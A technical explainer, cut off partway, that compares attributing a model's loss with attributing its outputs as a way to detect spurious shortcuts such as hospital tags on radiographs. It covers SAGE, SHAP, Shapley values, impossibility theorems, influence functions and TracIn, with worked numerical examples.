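# Attributing a Model's Errors Instead of Its Outputs to Find Spurious Reliance

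## What it means to attribute an error

In machine learning, attribution means dividing a number, usually the model's output, among the things that contributed to it. If a model gives a chest X-ray a 90% chance of showing pneumonia, output attribution might split that figure among the regions of the image, so that a doctor can see which ones raised it and which lowered it. Error attribution instead splits a measure of how wrong the model was, and people use it to look for the causes of the model's mistakes. A common cause is that the model has learned to use a clue that happened to match the right answers during training but has nothing to do with the task.

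The loss measures how wrong a model's output is for a single case by comparing it with the correct label. For classifiers, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the average loss over the training examples is small. The loss can also be computed for new cases if their correct labels are known.

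### What can receive credit or blame

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort attribution methods by what receives a share of the number being attributed. It can be the input features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, the training examples, or the model's internal components, such as neurons, attention heads (the units that move information between words) or whole layers. Separate research communities developed these methods, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they use much the same techniques: changing something and measuring the effect, computing a gradient, or fitting a simple linear model to the complicated one.

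Whether to attribute an error to input features, training examples, or model components depends on what one hopes to fix. Input features show what led to the error in that case, training examples show which data to inspect or remove, and components suggest a part to edit without retraining. Some methods combine these categories. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a wrong prediction to regions inside the training images. In its example, a model classified a sheep as a dog, and the most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian that looked like the sheep and one that contained both a dog and a sheep. In the mixed image, the map attributed the error to the part with the dog.

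### A hospital tag as a shortcut

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee radiographs. She does not know that the model relies on a tag the hospital adds to the image. The tag is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but has "no meaningful connection" to the task. The model's use of it is spurious reliance, and one can check for it by changing only the tag. To score this reliance, Adebayo and colleagues take untagged images that the model does not assign to the class associated with the tag, add the tag, and count how often the prediction switches to that class. They call a model spurious if this happens more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happens less than 10% of the time for every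 shortcut they test.

Suppose that in the training data every arthritic knee has the tag and no healthy knee does. Tagged arthritic knees and untagged healthy knees are agreeing cases, because the shortcut points to the correct label. Tagged healthy knees and untagged arthritic knees are conflicting cases. A model that uses only the tag gets every agreeing case right and every conflicting case wrong. Because the training data contain no conflicting cases, the model reaches a very low training loss, and we can't tell from that loss whether it has learned what arthritis looks like. This is an example of misgeneralization, in which a model learns a rule that fits the training data but gives unintended behaviour on new cases.

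Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two systems' pooled test images. (The AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A neural network trained on images from both systems scored 0.931 on new images from them but only 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

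To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in those rates. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those two systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641, respectively. They also trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, though it could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image. This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the token, but it shows that the images contain many clues to the hospital, most of which a person would never think to look for.

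### Which number, divided among what

Computing an attribution requires choosing which number to explain (the target) and what to divide it among (the influencers). Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use this distinction to compare their method, TracIn, with related methods, which differ in target, influencer, or both.

For input features, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, write the possible targets as formulas. Let $F(x_S)$ be the model's output for input $x$ when it has access only to the features in a set $S$. (Methods simulate the missing features in various ways, for example by blanking them or by averaging over plausible values.) Let $y$ be the correct label and $\ell$ the loss. Then the number to explain can be

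- the prediction for one case, $F(x_S)$;
- the loss on one case, $-\ell(F(x_S), y)$;
- the average loss over a dataset, $-\mathbb{E}[\ell(F(X_S), Y)]$.

The minus signs make informative features raise the value. Error attribution differs from output attribution because it depends on the label, which appears in both loss formulas but not in the formula for the prediction.

The terms a method uses don't reliably show whether it attributes errors or outputs. Some methods compute a loss between the model's output on a few features and its own output on all of them. They don't use the correct label, so they really explain outputs. Conversely, *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) defines the "output" as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Since $p = e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss, this output can be computed from the loss and vice versa,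 so attributing it is effectively error attribution.

SHAP, the best-known feature attribution method, divides a single prediction among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) even defines attribution as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, which instead divides the loss over a whole dataset.

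Methods that attribute a model's behaviour to its training examples differ in what they measure. Data Shapley, from *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), divides performance on held-out data, which is not used in training, among the training examples. Influence functions, an older statistical tool that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied to neural networks, usually explain the loss on one test case, as TracIn does. *MAGIC* (2025) lets the user choose the number to measure, and *Concept Influence* (2026) covers how to find the training data behind a chosen behaviour.

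COAR, the method in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), estimates how altering each component of a model would change a prediction. For language models, Tan, Zhang and colleagues' *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) takes the first wrong token (a word or piece of a word) and attributes the gap between its score and that of a correct alternative.

| Method | Number explained | Divided among | Uses the correct label? |
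|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Prediction for one case | Input features | No |
| Shapley values on the loss | Loss on one case | Input features | Yes |
| SAGE | Average loss over a dataset | Input features | Yes |
| Data Shapley | Performance on held-out data | Training examples | Yes |
| Influence functions | Loss on one test case, or its output | Training examples | Yes, for the loss |
| TracIn | Loss on one test case | Training examples | Yes |
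| MAGIC | Any number the user measures on the trained model | Training examples | If the chosen number does |
| Concept Influence | A chosen behaviour | Training examples | If the chosen behaviour does |
| Training feature attribution | Loss on one test image | Regions of training images | Yes |
| COAR | Prediction for one case | Components | If the chosen output does |
| Contrastive attribution | Score gap between a wrong and a correct token | Input tokens and internal states | Yes |

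### The Shapley value

Several of these methods rest on the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to share the proceeds of joint work. There is a set $D$ of $d$ players, and a value function $v$ gives the total $v(S)$ that any group $S$ of them achieves. Player $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big).$$

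The large bracket is the player's marginal contribution, or how much the total changes when $i$ joins a group $S$. The terms in front of it are the probability that $S$ is exactly the group already there when $i$ joins, if the players join one at a time in a random order. Player $i$ is equally likely to be in any of the $d$ positions, and for each position every group of the right size is equally likely to have joined before. The formula is therefore $i$'s average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

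Suppose a classifier receives a radiograph of a healthy knee with a hospital tag in the corner. The players are the knee and the tag, which can join in only two orders, and the total is the predicted probability of arthritis. The model predicts 0.50 with neither feature, 0.30 with the knee alone, 0.90 with the tag alone, and 0.80 with both. If the tag joins first, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.40. If it joins second, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.80, a contribution of 0.50. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The knee contributes −0.20 when it joins first and −0.10 when it joins second, so its value is −0.15.

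The two shares add up to 0.30, the difference between the prediction with both features and the prediction with neither. This is the efficiency property, which means that the shares always sum to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. The Shapley value also gives equal shares to players who always contribute equally and nothing to a player who never changes the total. If two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. No other rule has all of these properties. An exact calculation needs the total for all $2^d$ groups, so in practice people estimate the Shapley value from a sample.

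The Shapley formula works for any kind of player and any total, so the players can be training examples and the total can be a loss. The value function determines what a Shapley value explains.

### What the label adds

A second radiograph might get exactly the same four probabilities from the model but show an arthritic knee. The tag's share of the prediction would again be 0.45, because the calculation doesn't use the label. But the tag pushes the model towards a mistake on the healthy knee and towards the right answer on the arthritic one, and the loss reflects this difference. When both features are added, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.61 for the healthy knee and falls from 0.69 to 0.22 for the arthritic one. Because the tag raises the probability of arthritis whether it is added before or after the other feature, its share of the loss must be positive for the healthy knee and negative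 for the arthritic one.

The main argument for explaining errors is that an output attribution shows what moved the prediction but not whether the movement helped. Covert and colleagues write that methods that include the label measure whether a feature makes the prediction "more or less correct". The same distinction applies to training examples. A positive TracIn score means that training on an example reduced the test loss, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Representer points, an alternative method, explain the prediction score instead. Garima and colleagues point out that an example which raises this score lowers the loss if the model classified the test case correctly, but raises the loss if the model got the case wrong.

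Teams that run a model usually watch its average loss over time. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) argues for dividing that loss among the input features, so that engineers can find the faulty input directly instead of guessing why performance changed. This could also help people find shortcuts. Someone looking at output attributions has to recognise that a hospital tag is irrelevant, but a feature that keeps raising the loss looks suspicious even to someone who has never heard of hospital tags.

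### What the label costs

Attributing errors requires correct labels. In a hospital, these may arrive months later or never, and wrong labels lead to wrong attributions. When a language model writes free-form text, it may not even be clear what the correct output would have been. Tan and colleagues looked for single-token substitutions that would turn a failed answer into a successful one. They found a clear pair of wrong and replacement tokens for 40.7% of failures in mathematics, about 20% in coding and in instruction following, and 17.0% in long agentic tasks. Looser criteria would admit more cases, but under their strict criteria most failures had no clear alternative to compare with.

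A deeper problem is that a shortcut raises the loss only where it causes errors. Where the tag agrees with the label, it lowers the loss, so error attribution counts it as helpful. If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, the tag may also look helpful on average. On the pooled images of Zech and colleagues, where the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, a division of the loss would probably list the hospital's identity among the most useful features. Someone who knows that its share should be zero might still notice a large one, but they could have noticed the same thing in an output attribution, so error attribution would have no advantage.

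A harmful feature is not necessarily spurious. For example, a genuine sign of arthritis will raise the loss on the occasional healthy knee that shows it. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires subject expertise, and including the label in the calculation does not remove that need.

### What evidence would decide between them

A fair test needs a model that is known, from evidence other than attribution, to rely on a shortcut. The cleanest way to set this up is to plant the shortcut, use a check such as the spurious score to confirm that the model relies on it, and train a second model without the shortcut as a control. A good method should flag the shortcut in the first model and flag nothing in the second, preferably when used by someone who does not know what to look for. The comparison should also change only the quantity being explained,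 which is either the error or the output. If error attribution divides credit among training examples and output attribution divides it among pixels, that difference could be why one method does better.

Error attribution should be compared with output attribution that also uses the labels. Anyone who has the labels can compute ordinary output attributions and look only at the cases the model got wrong, which recovers some of the information in the loss without extra work. Error attribution has to beat this simple procedure, and beating output attributions on a random sample of cases would be a much weaker result.

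An attribution still needs to be tested. If it is correct, removing the blamed training examples and retraining, or editing the blamed component, should make the model rely less on the shortcut. Reliance should be measured on conflicting cases, or on pairs of inputs that differ only in the shortcut, because overall accuracy can also rise just from fixing a few wrong labels. Planted shortcuts may be easier to find than natural ones, so records of real use, where nobody planted the fault, also matter. Reward models, which learn from human preferences to score other models' answers, are a harder test because the "correct label" is itself a person's judgement and may contain the bias under investigation.

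## Theory: dividing a loss among input features

In SAGE, the players are a model's input features, and the total that a set of them achieves is the resulting reduction in the average loss over a dataset. Covert and colleagues define it as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big],$$

where $f_\varnothing$ is the model's average prediction and $f_S(X_S)$ is its prediction when it has only the features in $S$. With no features, $v$ is zero. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value in this game, so the values add up to the difference between the loss of the average prediction and the loss of the full model. A positive SAGE value means that the feature lowers the loss, and a negative one means that it raises it.

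Because $v$ is an average over cases, a feature's SAGE value is also the average of its Shapley values on the individual cases, with the loss on each case as the total. One could therefore compute SAGE by explaining the loss on every case and averaging the results, but Covert and colleagues found that this took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as estimating the average directly. Their algorithm works as follows:

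1. Draw a random case with its label, and compute the loss of the average prediction for that label.
2. Put the features in a random order and reveal them one at a time.
3. After each step, fill in the features that are still missing with sampled values, average the model's predictions over many such samples, and compute the loss of that average.
4. Credit the fall in the loss to the feature just revealed. A rise counts as negative credit.
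5. Repeat with new cases and new orders, and average each feature's credits.

The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions. The software can therefore estimate the sampling error as it runs and stop when the largest standard error falls below, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest values.

Suppose the loss is the negative log probability of the correct label and the model is optimal, meaning it gives every class its true probability given the features. Then $v(S)$ equals the mutual information $I(Y; X_S)$, which is how much knowing the features in $S$ reduces uncertainty about the label. If features are revealed in a random order and $S$ is the set revealed before feature $i$, then feature $i$'s SAGE value is the average of $I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$, the information it adds to what the features in $S$ already provide. This information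 can't be negative, so no feature of an optimal model has a negative SAGE value. A feature can look harmful only if the model is not optimal for the data used to compute the loss, for example because the model learned a rule that no longer holds in that data.

### Filling in the missing features

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so computing $f_S$ requires filling in the missing ones. Conditional sampling draws them from examples that share the known feature values, while marginal sampling draws them from the whole dataset. If a radiograph shows an arthritic knee and its hospital tag is missing, conditional sampling copies the tag from another radiograph of an arthritic knee, and marginal sampling copies it from any knee radiograph. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

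Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional sampling, which keeps $f_S$ as close as possible to the full model on average, links SAGE to mutual information, and avoids combinations of features that never occur. But conditional distributions are hard to estimate when there are many features, so their experiments used marginal sampling. The R package described in *xplainfi* (2026) offers both versions.

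The choice matters a great deal for shortcuts. Suppose there are two features, $c$ and $s$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal frequency. The label is $y = c$, so $c$ is the real sign of disease and $s$ is a shortcut, and in the training data they always agree. Three models make perfect predictions on these data: one uses only $c$, one uses only $s$, and one averages them. With squared loss, their SAGE values on the training data are:

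| Model | $c$, conditional | $s$, conditional | $c$, marginal | $s$, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = c$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| $f = s$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| $f = 0.5c + 0.5s$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With conditional sampling, revealing $s$ also determines $c$, because the two always occur together. The shortcut therefore receives half the credit even in the model that never uses it. No method that runs the two models only on combinations found in the training data could distinguish the models, because they make identical predictions on those combinations. Marginal sampling can distinguish them because it also creates conflicting cases, such as $c = 1$ with $s = -1$.

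Marginal sampling can produce inputs unlike the model's training data. Statisticians usually count this as a weakness, because the model's predictions can be erratic on such inputs. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, argues that marginal sampling addresses the effect of changing a feature, while conditional sampling addresses which features carry information about the prediction. Spurious reliance means that the output changes when only the shortcut changes, so marginal sampling is better for detecting it.

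Marginal sampling has its own weakness, because it can miss a feature's indirect influence. Covert and colleagues give the example of a model that depends on zip code, which is correlated with race. The marginal value for race may be zero even though information about race reaches the prediction through zip code. An auditor who wants to know whether that information has any influence would learn more from conditional sampling.

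### A model that half relies on a shortcut

The model $f = 0.5c + 0.5s$ shows how the label changes an attribution. The values for missing features below come from marginal sampling of the training data, so each feature averages zero. Scores are changes in the loss, so a positive score means that a feature is harmful, the reverse of SAGE's sign convention.

In the conflicting case $c = 1$, $s = -1$, the label is 1. The model predicts 0 with neither feature, 0.5 with $c$ alone, −0.5 with $s$ alone, and 0 with both. Output attribution therefore gives $c$ a share of +0.5 and $s$ a share of −0.5. The squared losses for the same four predictions are 1, 0.25, 2.25 and 1. Adding $s$ first raises the loss by 1.25 and adding it second raises the loss by 0.75, so its share of the loss is the average, +1.0. By the same calculation, $c$ has a share of −1.0, which means the shortcut $s$ increased the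 loss and the real sign $c$ reduced it.

In the agreeing case $c = s = 1$, the loss is 1 with neither feature, 0.25 with either one alone, and 0 with both. Each feature lowers the loss by 0.75 if it is added first and by 0.25 if it is added second, so the real sign and the shortcut get equal shares of −0.5.

If a share $p$ of the test cases agree, the shortcut's average score is

$$-0.5p + 1.0(1-p) = 1 - 1.5p.$$

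The score is zero when $p = 2/3$, the same as for a feature that the model ignores, even though switching $s$ still changes every prediction by 1. The shortcut looks harmful only when fewer than two-thirds of cases agree. If nine in ten agree, the score is −0.35 and the shortcut looks helpful.

Output attributions don't have this problem. The shortcut's output share has an absolute value of 0.5 in every case, so its average absolute share is 0.5 for any $p$. We can therefore detect the reliance even when the test data contain no conflicting cases, but we can't tell from this average that the reliance is a mistake, because $c$ has the same average.

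The label also adds less to the explanation of a single case than one might expect. Suppose that the model is a sum of functions of single features, as it is here, and let $a_i$ be feature $i$'s share of the output. With squared loss, its share of the loss is

$$-a_i\big[(y - f_\varnothing) + (y - f(x))\big].$$

The bracket adds the error of the average prediction to the error of the full model. It is the same for every feature, so the label can reverse all the signs or rescale all the shares, but it can't change which feature has the largest share in magnitude. (The next section covers a related equivalence for first-order methods.) Someone who knows the label can see from the output attribution alone that $s$ pushed the prediction the wrong way. The formula isn't exact if features interact, but it suggests that most of the benefit of using the loss comes from combining many cases.

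### Averaging the loss instead of the prediction

Applying SHAP to the loss, or loss SHAP, treats the loss as if it were the model's output. For each set of known features, it fills in the others from training rows, computes a loss for every row, and averages those losses. The calculation above averaged the predictions first and then computed a single loss. *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, a page in the SHAP software's documentation, shows how to do this for models made of decision trees. The software supports only sampling that treats features as independent. The starting point is the average loss over the training rows for the label in question, so it differs between labels.

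In the conflicting case, the training rows produce predictions of +1 and −1 equally often. With neither feature known, the losses are therefore 0 and 4, which average 2. The average is 0.5 with $c$ alone and 2.5 with $s$ alone, and the loss is 1 with both. In the agreeing case, the corresponding figures are 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The resulting shares are:

| Number explained | $c$, conflicting | $s$, conflicting | $c$, agreeing | $s$, agreeing |
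|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Loss, predictions averaged first | −1.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Loss, losses averaged | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The shortcut's average score is now $0.5 - 1.5p$, which is zero at $p = 1/3$. If half of the test cases agree, averaging the predictions first gives the shortcut a score of +0.25, so it looks harmful. Averaging the losses gives −0.25, so it looks helpful, even though the model, data and labels are the same.

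The difference comes from variance. The average of several squared errors equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions. When a feature is missing, the sampled values make the prediction vary, and revealing the feature removes some of that variance whether or not it moves the prediction towards the label. In this example, each feature gets a credit of 0.5 in every case for removing variance, which lowers all the scores by the same amount. Loss SHAP's zero point also depends on which rows supply the missing values. It would be at $p = 1/2$ if they came from the test data instead of the training data.

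The sign of an average score is therefore a poor test for a shortcut, because it depends on how many conflicting cases the test data contain and on a technical choice that many users won't know they have made.

Comparing two test sets is more informative. If the share of agreeing cases falls from 100% to 50%, the shortcut's score rises by 0.75 and the real sign's score falls by 0.25. These changes are the same whether one averages the predictions or the losses, provided the missing features come from the same training rows throughout. An engineer who doesn't know which cases conflict could still compare scores from the original hospital and a new one to find features that have become less helpful. Such a feature may be a shortcut, but a genuine sign of disease can also become less helpful if, for example, the new hospital's scanner shows it less clearly.

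### The impossibility theorems

Even a correctly computed attribution may not reveal how a model behaves. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who sees only the attribution for one case and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near that case. One might be that small changes to a feature have no effect on the output, and the other that they change it by at least $\varepsilon$. They formalize testing for a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, in this way.

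The main theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP with marginal sampling has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Completeness and linearity can therefore coexist, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is mistaken in describing the theorem as a proof that they cannot.

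There are also two assumptions about the data and the model:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline values lie outside the small neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood, combined with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

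Under these conditions, no test based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Every such test has specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, a limit that a coin flip ignoring the model also reaches. Sensitivity is the worst-case chance, over all models in the class, of detecting a model that depends on the feature, and specificity is the worst-case chance of clearing one that doesn't.

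The proof constructs pairs of models that have the same attribution but behave differently near the case $x$, such as one that is flat there and one that is steep. If a model uses only one feature, completeness and linearity force that feature's share to equal $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Changing the function far from $x$ changes the average, so the feature can have any share regardless of how the model behaves near $x$.

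A worst-case theorem does not establish whether trained models behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the case, such as gradients, did better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

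Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem for a model's output, but the argument also works for the loss. In a single case the label is fixed, so the loss is a function of the input, and loss SHAP divides it in a complete and linear way. The only complication is that a loss cannot be negative, which limits how far one can lower its average. One can still raise the average as much as necessary by making the predictions worse far from the case, which is enough to give a flat model and a steep model the same loss attribution.

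If the predictions are averaged before the loss is computed, the theorem doesn't apply directly, because the shares no longer add up to the loss minus its average. But a simpler counterexample shows that the problem remains even when the label is known. For a model with one active feature, that feature's share depends only on the label, the prediction at $x$ and the average prediction. A flat model and a steep model can have the same prediction at $x$ and the same average prediction, in which case their loss shares are equal whatever the label is.

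The theorem concerns small changes to a feature with many possible values, so it doesn't cover a shortcut such as a hospital tag, which is either present or absent. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, marginal sampling gives such a tag an output share of zero only if the tag has no effect, as long as the baseline contains images both with and without it. The theorem also concerns single cases, so it doesn't cover SAGE, which averages over a dataset. But SAGE can fail in a similar way. When two-thirds of the test cases agree, the shortcut's marginal SAGE value is zero both in the model that gives it half the weight and in the model that ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional sampling for future work, although they expect similar results.

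They recommend instead changing the feature and seeing what the model does. For ten pixels where a watermark appears, they calculate that about 20,000 model evaluations are enough to detect a dependence of a given size more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too steeply. Someone has to suspect the watermark before running this test, so attribution could still help identify which features to test.

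### Whether SAGE measures importance

Recent critics of SAGE mostly object to conditional sampling. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose a minimal requirement: a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. Conditional SAGE does not meet this requirement. In their example, two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depends on only one of them, but the other still gets a positive value. With squared loss and an optimal model, the irrelevant feature explains 36% of the predictable variance if it is added first and none if it is added second, so its share is the average of the two, 18%.

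Marginal SAGE meets the requirement, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove this for the optimal predictor, because they use the model only to learn about the world. Someone looking for spurious reliance wants to learn about the model itself, and its departure from the optimal predictor may be the fault they want to find. The framework also assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others. If a shortcut always agrees with the real sign, neither adds information to the other, so the requirement would give both zero importance.

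Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, write that "assigning shared Shapley credit to a proxy is not an error", because the Shapley value is meant to divide shared information. In their example, the outcome is $Y = ZW$ plus noise, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent, and a third feature $Q$ is a proxy for $Z$ with correlation $\rho$. $Q$ adds nothing once $Z$ and $W$ are known, but it helps predict $Y$ when only $W$ is known, because it is informative about $Z$. Its Shapley share is $\rho^2/6$ of the predictable variance, or 13.5% when the correlation is 0.9.

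This disagreement is largely about purpose. Giving credit to proxies makes sense if a hospital wants to know which measurements could replace an expensive one. But if an engineer wants to know whether a model uses a tag, credit for an unused proxy is a false alarm, even under a definition of importance that allows it.

Other criticisms concern the estimates. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report an objection by the statisticians Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman that a Shapley value combines so many subsets of features that its size is hard to interpret, and that the model may perform poorly on many of those subsets. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting error, which depends on how far the prediction from each subset falls short of the best possible prediction from those features, summed over all subsets. Running the sampling algorithm for longer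 doesn't remove this error.

Gnasso adds that earlier software for conditional SAGE lacked confidence intervals with established coverage, a known rate of containing the true value. One cause of error is that averaging only $B$ sampled predictions inflates the squared loss by their variance divided by $B$. Gnasso removes this bias by splitting the samples in half, computing an error from each half, and multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one. In simulations with 500 cases, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. However, Gnasso's version compares predictions from some of the features with the model's full prediction and never uses the label. Its values can't be negative, so it can't identify a feature that makes the model less accurate.

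Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can put every pair of features in order, stay the same across retraining, and be faithful to each model. Training can produce equally good models that rely on the correlated features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong for at least one of the models. This holds whatever number the ranking is based on, so it applies to losses as well as outputs. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

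Their solution is to average the attributions over at least 25 models and report ties between features that can't be separated. This is sensible for learning which features matter in general, but it could hide a fault in a particular model. If one training run produces a model that uses the shortcut and another produces one that uses the real sign, faithful attributions should differ between them.

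## Theory: tracing a loss to training examples

A model learns a shortcut from its training examples, so one can divide a test loss among those examples instead of the input features. The most direct way is to leave out one example, retrain, and see how the test loss changes, but doing this for 50,000 examples would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions and TracIn avoid retraining by using gradients, while data Shapley retrains on many subsets and averages the results.

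### Deriving the influence function

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on an example $z$, and $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ the average loss over the $n$ training examples. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize $R$. Koh and Liang give one training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training would instead find

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

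Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, because $R$ gives every example a weight of $1/n$. The derivation has four steps:

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
2. If $\epsilon$ is small, the new parameters are close to the old ones. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between them, and let $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Approximating both gradients by straight lines around $\hat\theta$ gives $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \big(H + \epsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\big)\Delta \approx 0$.
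3. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimizes $R$, and the term containing both $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$ is negligible because both are small. This leaves $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
4. By the chain rule, the test loss changes by its own gradient times $\Delta$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on the test loss:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

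A positive influence means that giving $z$ more weight would raise the test loss, so $z$ is harmful. Removing $z$ would change the test loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. Some later papers reverse the sign, so the meaning of a list of "most influential" examples depends on the convention used.

The Hessian describes how the training loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Where the loss curves steeply, even a small move raises the loss on the other training examples, which limits how far a single example can shift the parameters, while in a flat direction one example can shift them a long way.

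Koh and Liang show the effect with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. The influence is the product of three things: how unsure the model is about the test image, how unsure it is about the training image, and how similar the two images are, weighted by $H^{-1}$. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image of the same digit looks helpful and every image of the other digit looks harmful, but many of the harmful images actually show the same digit as the test image.

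For a smaller example, take the real sign $c$ and the shortcut $s$ from the previous section, and train the model $f = w_1c + w_2s$ with squared loss plus a penalty of $0.2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which favours small weights. If 10% of the training rows are conflicting cases, the weights are $w_1 = 0.7$ and $w_2 = 0.2$, so the model still relies partly on the shortcut. Each conflicting training row then has an influence of −2.5 on the loss of a conflicting test case, and each agreeing row has an influence of zero. If half of the rows conflict, $w_2$ falls to zero and the influence of each conflicting row is only −0.09.

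Conflicting rows are therefore 27 times as influential when they are rare. A factor of nine comes from the model's larger errors on the conflicting cases, and a factor of three from the Hessian, because fewer such rows constrain the parameters.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, so it has a single minimum and an invertible Hessian. It also assumes that training has reached that minimum. Neural networks usually violate these assumptions. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible.

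The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Computing and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $p$ parameters, which is infeasible for a model with millions of them. Koh and Liang instead approximate $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, without forming the Hessian itself. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this approximation once for each test case and then need only one dot product for each training example.

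### TracIn's sum over checkpoints

TracIn scores a training example by how much the training steps on it changed the test loss, rather than by what would have happened without it. Garima and colleagues first define an ideal version for training that uses one example at a time. The ideal score of $z$ is the sum of how much the loss on the test case $z'$ falls each time the model trains on $z$. The scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the test loss over training.

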